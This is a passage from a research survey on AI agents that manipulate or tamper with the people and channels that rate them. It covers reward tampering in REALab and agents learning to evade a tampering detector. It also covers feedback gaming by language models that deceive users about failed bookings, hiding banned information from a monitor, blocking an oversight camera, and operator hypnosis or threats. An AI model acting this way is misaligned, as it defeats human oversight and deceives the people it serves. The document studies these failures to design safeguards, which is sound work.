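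Ten-step episodes aren't safe either, because the operator remembers the previous episode. When careful work and reports tie, Cohen and colleagues let the agent choose between them arbitrarily. If it chooses at random, half of all episodes end with a report. If that report counts toward the next episode, the agent needs only nine more, and earns 9 × 0.5 + 1 = 5.5 instead of 5. If the previous episode ended with six reports in a row, the agent needs four more, and earns 2 + 6 = 8. An agent that doesn't care about the next episode can therefore leave the operator in a state that gives the next episode's agent a reason to complete the run of ten reports.

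Replacing the operator after each episode would reset the count, unless the new operator reads the old transcripts, but it would not affect the gain within a 20-step episode. Cohen mentions in his post that the earliest version of the design included an "amnesia antechamber", which he dropped when the new starting beliefs made it unnecessary for the theorem. If it had made departing operators forget the episode, as the name suggests, it would also have reset the count.

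Replying to Dai's comment that the agent would take over the operator's mind if it could, Cohen accepts that the theorem rules out goals in the outside world but guarantees nothing about what happens to the person in the room. Dai put the probability that hypnosis or something like it is the best way to earn reward above 90%, given enough interaction and long enough answers. His examples of "something like it" include a world view in which the AI deserves generous treatment and a run of answers that feel deeply insightful. Dai suggested limiting the number and length of the answers, but in the running example this works only if the limit is tight and nothing carries over.

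### The case for tinkering

Cohen and colleagues don't consider a deceived operator dangerous. If the agent has no goals outside the room, people can find out that an answer was wrong, change the set-up and try again, as engineers do with ordinary software. For example, after a convincing answer fails, a better-informed team could enter the room to hear a new proposal, then ask in the next episode for the best argument that it will fail. In the online discussion, Cohen describes sending in a cancer researcher, who then tests the agent's idea outside and returns knowing why it failed. He expects that, over many rounds, correct answers would become the easiest way to convince the researcher.

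Dai objected that each counterargument is also chosen because it sounds good, so the questioner would have to ask for an argument against the counterargument, and so on, through an exponentially growing tree of arguments. Christiano objected that the method gives "answers that look good to a human", and that its users will fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen didn't dispute the exponential growth and relied on operators getting better at spotting bad reasoning, but an agent that persuades operators works against that improvement.

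Cohen also proposed a second operator, who would watch the first for signs of hypnosis and whose only power would be to end the episode. This helps if the first operator changes suddenly. But in the running example, each report looks like normal work, so the second operator would have nothing to react to until the tenth report, and by then might have been persuaded too.

Another commenter thought that such measures could make matters worse. They argued that the agent is safe mainly because it can easily get maximum reward by influencing the operator, and that if the operator resists, it will look for a harder way, such as using the computer's own circuits to affect matter outside. Cohen disagreed, saying that the agent is safe because it has no goals outside the room, which depends entirely on the box being secure. He conceded that the design isn't safe if the box can leak in that way. The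 disagreement is therefore mostly about the physics and engineering of the box, which the theorem assumes is secure.

### The operator who goes home

The design is useful only because the operator can act between episodes on what the agent has taught them, but this also lets side effects out. Dai worried less about an operator who tries to take over the world than about one who comes out with bad but extremely persuasive ideas and spreads them. He also pointed out that repeatedly adjusting the same design gives more chances to hit on a harmful form of persuasion than switching to an entirely different design after the first.

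Cohen replied that the agent gains nothing from what operators do after leaving, so it doesn't select ideas for their power to spread. He argued that surprising results rarely happen unless something is searching for them. Most devoted followers of an unusual cause never achieve much, and the agent has no reason to give the operator the skills to do so. He compared the worry to the fear that the first nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, which people were right to check.

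The reply is reasonable for ideas whose effects are unrelated to what the agent gains from. It is less convincing for the operator's opinion of the agent, because a belief that the agent deserves full marks earns reward inside the room. The agent therefore has a reason to make that belief strong, and a strong belief will probably last. An operator who holds it may argue for longer episodes, more operators or a less expensive room. The agent would not be aiming for these outcomes, but they would follow from the belief it did try to create.

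The agent could also threaten the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider this more serious than deception, because an agent that demands high reward in exchange for not causing damage outside has no reason to call off the damage afterwards. They give two reasons for thinking the danger isn't extreme. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. And a threat of worldwide catastrophe is probably not the most believable one the agent could make.

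The first reply works if the operator recognises the threat and is willing to discard the episode's results. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might unknowingly act for the agent. An operator who doesn't know which of the agent's answers would do harm can be sure of avoiding harm only by using none of them.

### Before the limit

Theorem 5 covers only what happens eventually, without specifying when. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and that people could easily teach it this during exploratory episodes. Because the agent never sees the outside world directly, it should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there.

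The weak point of this argument is the memory. An agent that has seen the reward stop every time the door opened has learned that the operator stops entering rewards then. No episode has tested whether a later change to the computer would still affect its reward. The penalty on space is meant to settle this question, but the proof guarantees that it does so only from some unknown episode on.

In the discussion of the early version, Cohen suggested letting the mentor run the first episodes, so that the agent wouldn't act until part of the danger had passed. He acknowledged that this would postpone the rest of the danger, because the agent's predictions about its own behaviour improve only when it acts. In his view, an agent in that interval would be dangerous only if it were confused, like a badly trained self-driving car, and he couldn't think of a plausible world-model that would make it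 dangerous on purpose.

The early version also shows how hard it is to get the starting beliefs right. It penalised slow programs instead of large ones. Christiano pointed out that a program could avoid the penalty by computing its predictions for a huge number of episodes in advance and storing them in a table, so the penalty would have no effect until an extremely late episode. Dai added that the most probable world-model might be a simulation of intelligent beings who predict the room accurately for purposes of their own. Cohen estimated the chance of something like this under the original scheme at about one in five, which he called very high, and changed the scheme. The space penalty handles Christiano's objection much better, because a table carried into an episode takes up cells.

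### The journal version

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) keeps the room, the two human roles and all five theorems. The main change is to the penalty. A Turing machine can store information in its internal states as well as on its tape, and doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell. The 2019 penalty counted only cells, so a model that wasn't benign could have kept extra memory in its states without being penalized for it. The new penalty counts ℓ + log₂ S cells for a machine with S states. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the new starting beliefs have finite entropy, a condition of Theorem 1 that the 2019 paper required without proving.

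The new count allows small differences in space. A machine that goes from 1,000 states to 1,010 uses about 0.014 more cells, and even with β at 10⁻⁸, the penalty is a reduction of only about 23%. Theorem 5 still holds as β approaches 0, but it may now require a far smaller β than before. The journal version repeats the data from the OpenAI Gym leaderboard and adds no new data.

Cohen and colleagues also describe two variants that aim for correct answers, not just convincing ones. The first uses AI debate, a proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei in which two agents argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. In an ordinary debate, either agent would gain by seizing enough power to decide who wins. In this variant, both agents are in the room with the operator, and both lose if the door opens early.

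In the earlier online discussion, Dai doubted that having an opponent would protect the judge from persuasion. A losing agent could claim that the other was taking over the judge's mind, and the judge could not safely listen to the reply. Cohen suggested that if one side makes this claim, the judge should stop reading the other side and give the accuser a 25% chance of winning. Dai pointed out that this would reward attempts to take over the judge's mind, because an agent caught trying would still win 75% of the time. Cohen assumed in reply that exposing an attempt to confuse a judge is easier than making one, and neither of them knew how to test that without a very capable AI.

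The second variant changes what the agent gains from persuasion. There is no reward. At the end of each episode, the operator considers a described event and enters the probability that it will happen. The agent tries to maximise its expected value of

log(operator's probability) if the event happens, and log(1 − operator's probability) if it doesn't

The agent learns from a log which events happened. It predicts the log as a sequence that its actions don't affect, so it doesn't expect to be able to rig the results.

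Suppose the agent believes that an event has a 90% chance. Its expected score is −0.69 if the operator says 50%, −0.33 if the operator says 90%, and −0.47 if the agent persuades the operator to say 99%. In the running example, an agent that is 99% sure that the shortcut ruins later rewards has an expected score of about −0.06 if the operator agrees, and about −4.6 if ten reports have convinced the operator that the chance of ruin is only 1%. The agent therefore no longer has an incentive to persuade the operator of something false, at least about the event in question.

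The operator's other beliefs have no such protection. The agent could lead the operator to the right number with a false explanation, since only the number counts. If the operator chooses the event, the agent also has a reason to steer the conversation towards events that are easy to predict. Cohen noticed a related flaw in his first sketch of the idea, in which the operator had to make a random prediction after hearing the agent's answer. With a simple scoring rule, the agent would ignore the operator's question and advise betting against every proposed drug, because most drugs don't work.

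## Separating the question from the agent's other actions

The sealed room cuts the agent off from the outside world but leaves the operator exposed to persuasion. Three other repairs keep the mentor in the open world and change what the agent learns from, so that influencing the mentor no longer raises its score. Decoupled approval scores the agent on a question it chose independently of its action. Path-specific objectives leave the mentor's disposition out of the calculation. MONA trains each action only on the score for its own step.

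### Feedback the agent can corrupt

Kumar and colleagues describe the problem with a corrupt feedback MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model in reinforcement learning, and consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The corrupt version adds an exchange with whoever gives the feedback, here the mentor. At each step:

1. In state *s*, the agent takes an action *a* and puts a query *k* to the mentor.
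2. The mentor forms a true judgement, δ(*s*, *k*).
3. The action moves the world to a new state *s′*.
4. The agent receives c(*s′*, *k*, δ(*s*, *k*)), where c is the corruption function.

The agent never sees the true reward, which is used only to evaluate the agent. For a personal assistant, the true reward reflects the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation, and c describes how far the user's reported preferences depart from them. In the running example, c leaves the mentor's judgement unchanged until the tenth report and changes it from then on. If c is unrestricted, no agent can learn, because c might replace every judgement with the same number. Any guarantee therefore has to assume limits on c.

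### Asking about one action and taking another

In the method of Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, the feedback is an approval score. The mentor rates how good an action would be, counting its long-run consequences, and the agent maximises the score at each step separately. If the agent asks about the action it takes, that action can still change its own rating. The agent therefore draws *a* and *k* independently from the same policy π, carries out *a*, and learns only from the score for *k*:

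θ_new = θ + α × c(*s′*, *k*, δ(*s*, *k*)) × ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the step size, and ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) is the direction that makes *k* more likely. The key assumption is that corruption adds some amount c_s′ to the score, which may depend on the new state but not on the query. The expected update is then

E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + c_s′) × ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) × ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] + E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)]

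The second term splits into a product because c_s′ depends on *a*, and *a* is independent of *k*. The last factor is zero because π(*k*) × ∇ log π(*k*) equals ∇π(*k*), and these gradients sum to 0 over all *k* since the probabilities always sum to 1. On average, the agent therefore learns what it would have learned from an uncorrupted score. When *k* and *a* are the same action, the term doesn't split, because the score is higher exactly when the agent has tampered.

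Uesato and colleagues also give a version for Q-learning. The agent asks about some actions more often than others, and unless the method corrects for this, it can converge on tampering.

### When the influence lasts

The algebra applies to each state separately, so a lasting change in the mentor does no harm if it shifts every score equally. But a lasting change in the mentor's opinions can do harm. Suppose the agent in the running example has filed nine reports, and the sound mentor would score careful work and reports at 0.5 each and the shortcut at 0.099, its long-run value. The table shows what the decoupled agent learns if a tenth report changes the mentor in one of three ways.

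| Effect of the tenth report on the mentor's scores | If the effect lasts one step | If the effect is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 to every score | Ranking unchanged | Ranking unchanged |
| Gives 1 to every action | Ranking unchanged, with smaller gaps | No ranking left, so learning stops |
| Gives the shortcut 0.9 | Shortcut ranks first only if the agent files the tenth report more than about half the time | Shortcut ranks first |

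Only the first row meets the assumption of Uesato and colleagues. In the third row, a brief change corrupts only the answers given on steps right after the agent files a tenth report, and sound answers outweigh them if such steps are rare. A permanent change corrupts every later answer, and the agent learns to take the shortcut. These results come from applying the update rule to the invented example.

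Decoupling also relies on one-step optimisation. If the agent also counted later scores, it would gain from the tenth report in the first two rows, because a more generous mentor would assign them.

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only for queries about the same action. They suspect that the method still works if such actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to future work. Decoupling also doesn't help when the question itself is persuasive, because the mentor reads the question whether or not the agent carries out the action.

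Decoupling removes the agent's incentive to file the tenth report, but the agent can still change the mentor by chance. Suppose ten reports in a row persuade the mentor to add 0.5 to every score, and the agent chooses at random between careful work and reports whenever they tie. Without decoupling, the agent reaches nine reports in a row after 1,022 steps on average and then always files the tenth. With decoupling, it also chooses the tenth at random, and the first run of ten takes 2,046 steps on average, so the repair only doubles the time before the mentor changes.

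### The REALab experiments

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulator in which the feedback channel is a physical object. An avatar collects apples in a three-dimensional room, and the distance between two blocks stores its latest score. The avatar can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every later reading.

Uesato and colleagues compared several agents on a task with small apples worth 1 and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. They counted an episode as tampering if the score in the blocks ever differed from the true score by more than 10. The approval scores came from a neural network that had learned the task with a secure reward channel.

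| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

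The first agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent with a secure channel gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a fair estimate of how often tampering happens by accident. The better of the decoupled agents matched that rate.

The approval agents without decoupling collected apples as intended but tampered whenever their route took them next to a block. One-step optimisation removed their incentive to seek out the blocks, but they could still gain by using one within reach.

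Training an agent against a check can teach it to evade the check. The detector caught an ordinary tampering agent in 98% of episodes. When Uesato and colleagues added the detector's penalty to the reward, the new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. The approval network, by contrast, did not check for tampering, so the decoupled agents' results didn't depend on detecting it.

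Kumar and colleagues' results for an agent that learned from demonstrations are also relevant to mentors who supply actions. They note that the agent could in theory have made the demonstrator easier to copy by fixing the register at a constant. They saw no tampering, though the agent did somewhat worse than the demonstrator.

These results are from 2020 and concern tampering with a channel, not with a person. The network that gave approval had fixed opinions. Moving a block mainly shifts the scores, as in the first row of the table of persuaded mentors, although Uesato and colleagues say their assumption doesn't hold exactly in REALab. The experiments don't show what happens when influence makes the mentor prefer the wrong action.

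They also needed about 100 million steps per agent, with a score available at every step. A person would find decoupled questions harder to answer than ordinary ones, because nobody sees what the action being asked about would have led to.

### Leaving the mentor's disposition out of the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat decoupled approval as one case of a more general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their example is a person's political beliefs, and a mentor's disposition also fits. The agent's objective for an action *a* is then

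the expected utility if the agent takes *a*, but the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action

Separating the question from the agent's other actions removes every arrow in the causual influence diagram that runs from those actions, or from the rest of the state, into the mentor's disposition. No path then runs from the decision through the disposition to the utility, so by the path criterion the agent has no incentive to control the disposition. Decoupled approval fits this pattern because it uses a second draw from the agent's own policy as the default.

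The table applies the objective to three versions of the running example at a discount of 0.9, with careful work as the default. In each version, the agent files ten reports, and careful work is worth 0.5.

| Version | Ordinary value of ten reports | Path-specific value |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor gives the reward, and gives full marks once persuaded | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Only the mentor may take the shortcut, and the reward leaves out the damage | 0.64 | 0.50 |
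| Reports pay 0.51, the mentor takes over after ten steps, and the reward counts the damage | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The repair works in the first two rows, where the agent no longer gains from persuasion because its objective is calculated as if the mentor were still sound. In the third row, the repair makes things worse. Like the pessimistic agent, the path-specific agent ignores the loss from a persuaded mentor, so it files the reports to gain an extra hundredth of a point per step, whereas an ordinary agent would leave the mentor alone.

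Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. The mentor in the running example isn't stable, because ten ordinary reports are enough to persuade it.

### What the default requires

The objective combines the results of the agent's action with a mentor whom, as in counterfactual learning, nobody can observe once the agent has departed from the default. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem by which, beyond a single step, no experiment can identify such path-specific effects without further assumptions. A simulator can rerun the same random events with a different action. For a real mentor, the designer needs an approximation, and they suggest three:

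- a policy baseline, which predicts the mentor's disposition under a trusted default policy
- a state baseline, which applies a rule for how the disposition usually changes by itself
- a fixed state, which assumes that the disposition stays as it is now

Using the fixed state requires the least knowledge, since the designer has to know only what the mentor is like now and how that affects the score. Even this is difficult, because someone has to observe the mentor's beliefs and decide which parts of the mentor's mind are delicate.

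Counterfactual learning compares the agent with a fixed default history, whereas each of these three baselines restarts from the present state. For example, suppose an agent can reach an ice cream by a long path worth 1 or a short path worth 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while a path-specific agent takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

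Farquhar and colleagues consider this a desirable response to changed circumstances. When the agent has a mentor, it will therefore exploit persuasion it caused unintentionally. After ten accidental reports, the mentor is already persuaded in every baseline that starts from the present. If the reward leaves out the damage, the agent then has an incentive to hand its decisions to that mentor.

They also tested the method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow fonder of whatever they see. All three baselines slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, even when the system recommended articles at random. The simulation has no true measure of what users ought to prefer, so the result doesn't show whether the remaining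 changes were for the better.

### Training each step separately

Researchers at Google DeepMind published myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) in 2025. It applies one-step optimisation to language models. Because the agent ignores later rewards, any foresight has to come from the overseer who gives the approval score. The overseer judges whether the action looks useful for the rest of the task, without seeing its results.

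*MONA* compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. An automated judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.
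- The same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more critically than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. Swapping the nationality didn't affect the MONA model's results.
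- In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. Ordinary training led the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes. MONA's agent pushed in one.

The programming task is the closest to a mentor whose judgement the agent can change, because the agent's first step determines how strictly its second is judged. Ordinary training gave the model an incentive to make that judgement less strict, and MONA removed the incentive. None of the three settings includes a person whose opinions change.

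The length of the planning horizon matters, as the running example shows. Suppose the mentor provides the reward and gives full marks for the tenth report and every later one. An agent that maximises each score separately and breaks ties at random needs 1,023 steps on average to persuade the mentor. An agent that maximises the sum of five successive scores starts completing the run deliberately once it has filed five reports by chance, and persuades the mentor after 67 steps on average. In Camera Dropbox, too, longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, but when the approval scores were noisy, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

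### Where the approval comes from

MONA removes the incentive to prepare the mentor for later steps. Whether it also prevents side effects depends on what the overseer can foresee. *MONA* proves that if the approval for an action equals the true value of letting an expert carry on from there, the agent does at least as well as that expert. The table treats the mentor in the running example as the expert and shows two possible approval scores for filing one more report. The first applies when the reward counts the damage from the shortcut, and the second when the reward omits that damage and only the mentor may take the shortcut.

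| Reports in a row so far | Approval for careful work | Approval for another report, damage counted | Approval for another report, damage omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.497 | 0.503 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

When the scores include the damage, they steer the agent away from every additional report, so it avoids both the incentive and the side effect. But a mentor can give such scores only if it foresees how ten reports would change its judgement. A mentor that doesn't foresee this would give both actions 0.5, and the agent might then persuade it by accident.

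When the approval scores omit the damage, they reward every step towards persuading the mentor, even though the agent looks only one step ahead. This is because each score reflects what the persuaded mentor would go on to do. The advantage is tiny at the start of a run and grows with each report. These results come from the invented example.

*MONA* found the same effect in the loan task. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result a frozen copy of the model got by finishing the task, a method they call conceptually related to decoupled approval. The trained model couldn't coordinate with its later self, but it learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to that tone. Approval from a third party can fail in a similar way. If the overseer relies on a prediction market, traders may notice the hidden nationality and predict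 a high reward, and the overseer will approve the summary without knowing why it works.

*MONA* therefore ranks the ways of producing approval from safest and most restrictive to least. The overseer's own prediction comes first, and the observed final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning, comes last.

### The cost, and a first follow-up

Agents trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. Ordinary training can discover such a move from its results, but an overseer would probably have rated it poorly. *MONA* therefore advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, which it judged to have limited potential for harm, and presented the method as preparation for much more capable systems.

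It also states that MONA does not guarantee how an agent will behave. An agent may set up a long scheme by accident because the first steps happen to look good, and a language model may have tendencies that its reward never encouraged.

Heath (2026), an independent researcher, has since begun to test MONA with approval from an imperfect source in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath first checked the data released with the original work, in which an ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA's agent never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the exact approval scores with two simple trained classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of blocking the camera. The agent's approval was the difference between the two estimates.

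The best agent trained in this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns against reading this as a safety result, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations ran only once. With longer training, the agent might have learned either to do the task or to block the camera.

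## Testing trained agents for influence on the people who answer them

The REALab and MONA experiments didn't involve people whose opinions might change. Other experiments come closer to an agent with a mentor. They show that some training methods, but not others, can lead systems to change their own future inputs and exploit whoever rates them. None of these experiments compares a mentor's later answers with earlier ones.

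### Selection can undo myopia

Several of the repairs rely on an agent that optimises only its current reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such agents continue to do so. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour, such as a mentor's answers drifting because of the agent's reports.

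In the main test, an agent plays a simple game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step, whatever it does then. An agent that always cooperates averages half a point more per step than one that never does. An agent that counts only the current reward has no reason to cooperate, and it passes the test if it does not cooperate. In a mentor setting, cooperating would correspond to a small sacrifice that puts the mentor in a more generous mood.

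Krueger and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning and with REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. In some runs they added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

| Training method, all with one-step rewards | Does the agent cooperate? | With context swapping |
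|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Almost never | Not needed |
| REINFORCE, with population-based training | Often, if the population is large and the selection frequent | Rarely, though up to 20% of the time in small populations |
| REINFORCE, with a second REINFORCE loop that adds up rewards over several steps | Often | Rarely |
| Q-learning | Mostly, in 10 of 30 runs | Never as its main behaviour |

The reward is the same in every row. Selection favours cooperators because a learner that cooperated at the last step scores higher at this one. The Q-learning agent was not under selection and did not look ahead, but it could still learn to cooperate. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation paired with the good results of earlier cooperation. It cooperated only when the experimenters started it in a cooperative state and gave it an invented memory of a defection that went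 badly. Otherwise, it always defected.

A developer can apply the same kind of selection by hand. Suppose the operator in the running example gives full marks after ten reports in a row, and a company trains several myopic agents. One agent happens to settle on reports and another on careful work. Over 20 steps, as in the sealed room, the first earns 15 and the second 10. If the company keeps the agent with the best ratings, it will choose the one that persuades its operator, although no agent had an incentive to persuade the operator. This example is an inference from the experiments, not a result in the paper.

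Context swapping, the remedy in the last column, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner collects the benefit of its sacrifice. It didn't noticeably reduce the drift in users' interests in a more realistic simulation, where a news service recommends articles to ten types of user and each recommendation raises the user's interest in that topic. Krueger and colleagues built this drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only how much selecting recommenders for accuracy adds to it. With selection, the recommenders improved faster and users' interests moved faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a weak system can look harmless because it isn't yet good enough to find the strategy. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is the wrong tool for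 this simulation because the copies of the user population diverge and then call for different behaviour.

The equivalent for mentors would be to rotate agents among people. The same problem could arise if those people differ, and every mentor would still be exposed to whatever the agents do by accident.

Even a truly myopic agent still has some incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show clickbait, which earns more clicks today but lowers the user's trust afterwards. A system that looks one step ahead always shows it, whereas one with a longer horizon avoids it because it accounts for the later loss. A short horizon can therefore make an agent ignore the later losses from influence as well as the later gains.

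### Language models trained on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In most settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, played both the assistant and the users, who rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations good and the bottom sixteenth bad, then trained the assistant on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only examples labelled good or bad. They repeated this process over several rounds.

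The assistant had already had safety training and behaved well almost everywhere at the start. Within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to please users in all four settings:

- In therapy conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to hear that drinking, violence or theft was acceptable.
- When a booking failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of it.
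- When users wondered whether to take up something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks.
- It agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour, and so did models trained with a method that used only the best conversations. Williams and colleagues conclude that the imperfect ratings, not the training method, caused the behaviour.

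Most people in therapy would not reward encouragement to drink, so the researchers also tried populations in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to give those users harmful advice and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. In the first version of the experiment, a character note described the gameable users as gullible, but the model learned even faster when the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue.

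In the variant most relevant to mentors, gameable and non-gameable users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half of the users were gameable, and Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with that share. An agent that repeatedly questions one mentor similarly gets information about what that mentor will let pass.

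These results show that a model can learn which users to exploit, but they mostly do not show that it changes them. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" instead of tampering because the model exploits weaknesses users already have. The setting in which users ask for advice comes closest to lasting influence. The assistant's first reply affects whether the user goes ahead, and users who do tend to give higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. Training greatly increased the share who went ahead. The agent can therefore affect later feedback by influencing the person, though only over two turns, and the researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to lead to pleasant experiences.

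They also tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence against the prediction that longer horizons strengthen the incentive.

Results with human evaluators are similar. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When they instead used a perfect reward, based only on whether an answer was correct or a program passed all its tests, correctness rose but human approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the explanations were unconvincing. A mentor's approval rate is therefore a poor way to tell whether an agent is improving or its mentor is getting worse.

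### What the safeguards achieved

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Harmful behaviour hardly fell, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

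In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. Telling the filter that users couldn't see the error messages and that hiding an error counted as deception made little difference. As with the tampering detector in REALab, training an agent against a reviewer of its messages to the mentor may just make its steering subtler.

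Standard checks also missed the problem. Scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often didn't change after the harmful training, and when 2% of users were gameable, they matched those of the original model. Adding safety examples improved the scores without reducing the harm in therapy conversations. The assistant's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, because the assistant almost always justified harmful advice there as good for the user.

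Penalizing the influence itself worked better in an earlier simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) scores a recommender by three sets of tastes: those its users have after using it, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. The results below are for the version trained with full knowledge of the simulated users.

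| Tastes used to score the recommendations | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' starting tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised recommender looks better when judged only by the tastes it has produced. The other two rows show that its users would not have wanted those recommendations without its influence. The penalty lowers the score in the first row by about 30%. Like path-specific objectives, it also requires an estimate of how people would have changed without the system.

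### Agents that ask for approval

We know of no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measures whether an agent's requests for approval or clarification change the mentor's later answers. The available studies each cover part of the question.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, instructed AI agents to win approval from an AI overseer for requests that it had grounds to refuse. Averaged over three settings, approval rose by about 31 percentage points when the agents were told to deceive, 19 when they were told to persuade and 6 when they were told to coerce. Part of the rise came from extra chances, because these agents could continue after a refusal, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. The study shows that agents can influence an overseer in these ways, but not that they would try to without instructions. Each run also covered a single request, so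 the study doesn't show whether the overseer would have judged the next one differently.

Studies of people suggest that the more common danger is a mentor who gradually stops paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop looking closely at what they approve. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners tended to supervise an agent less closely as their confidence in it grew. About 40% of survey respondents said they let the agent run with little active monitoring, while 31% said they reviewed its changes step by step.

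In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on web pages designed to mislead users. They narrowed their attention to the path the agent had chosen, and one participant never saw the other products on the page. These are side effects, so removing the agent's incentive to influence people would not prevent them. These studies rely largely on what people said about their own behaviour, and they don't compare a mentor's answers to the same questions before and after the mentor works with an agent.

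*UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that an agent under test had used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer was not a mentor, because the agent had not handed them any decision.

### A before-and-after test

Anyone who runs an agent with a mentor can directly measure how the mentor's judgements change. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's judgements with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. A control mentor who never interacts with the agent can serve as that baseline.

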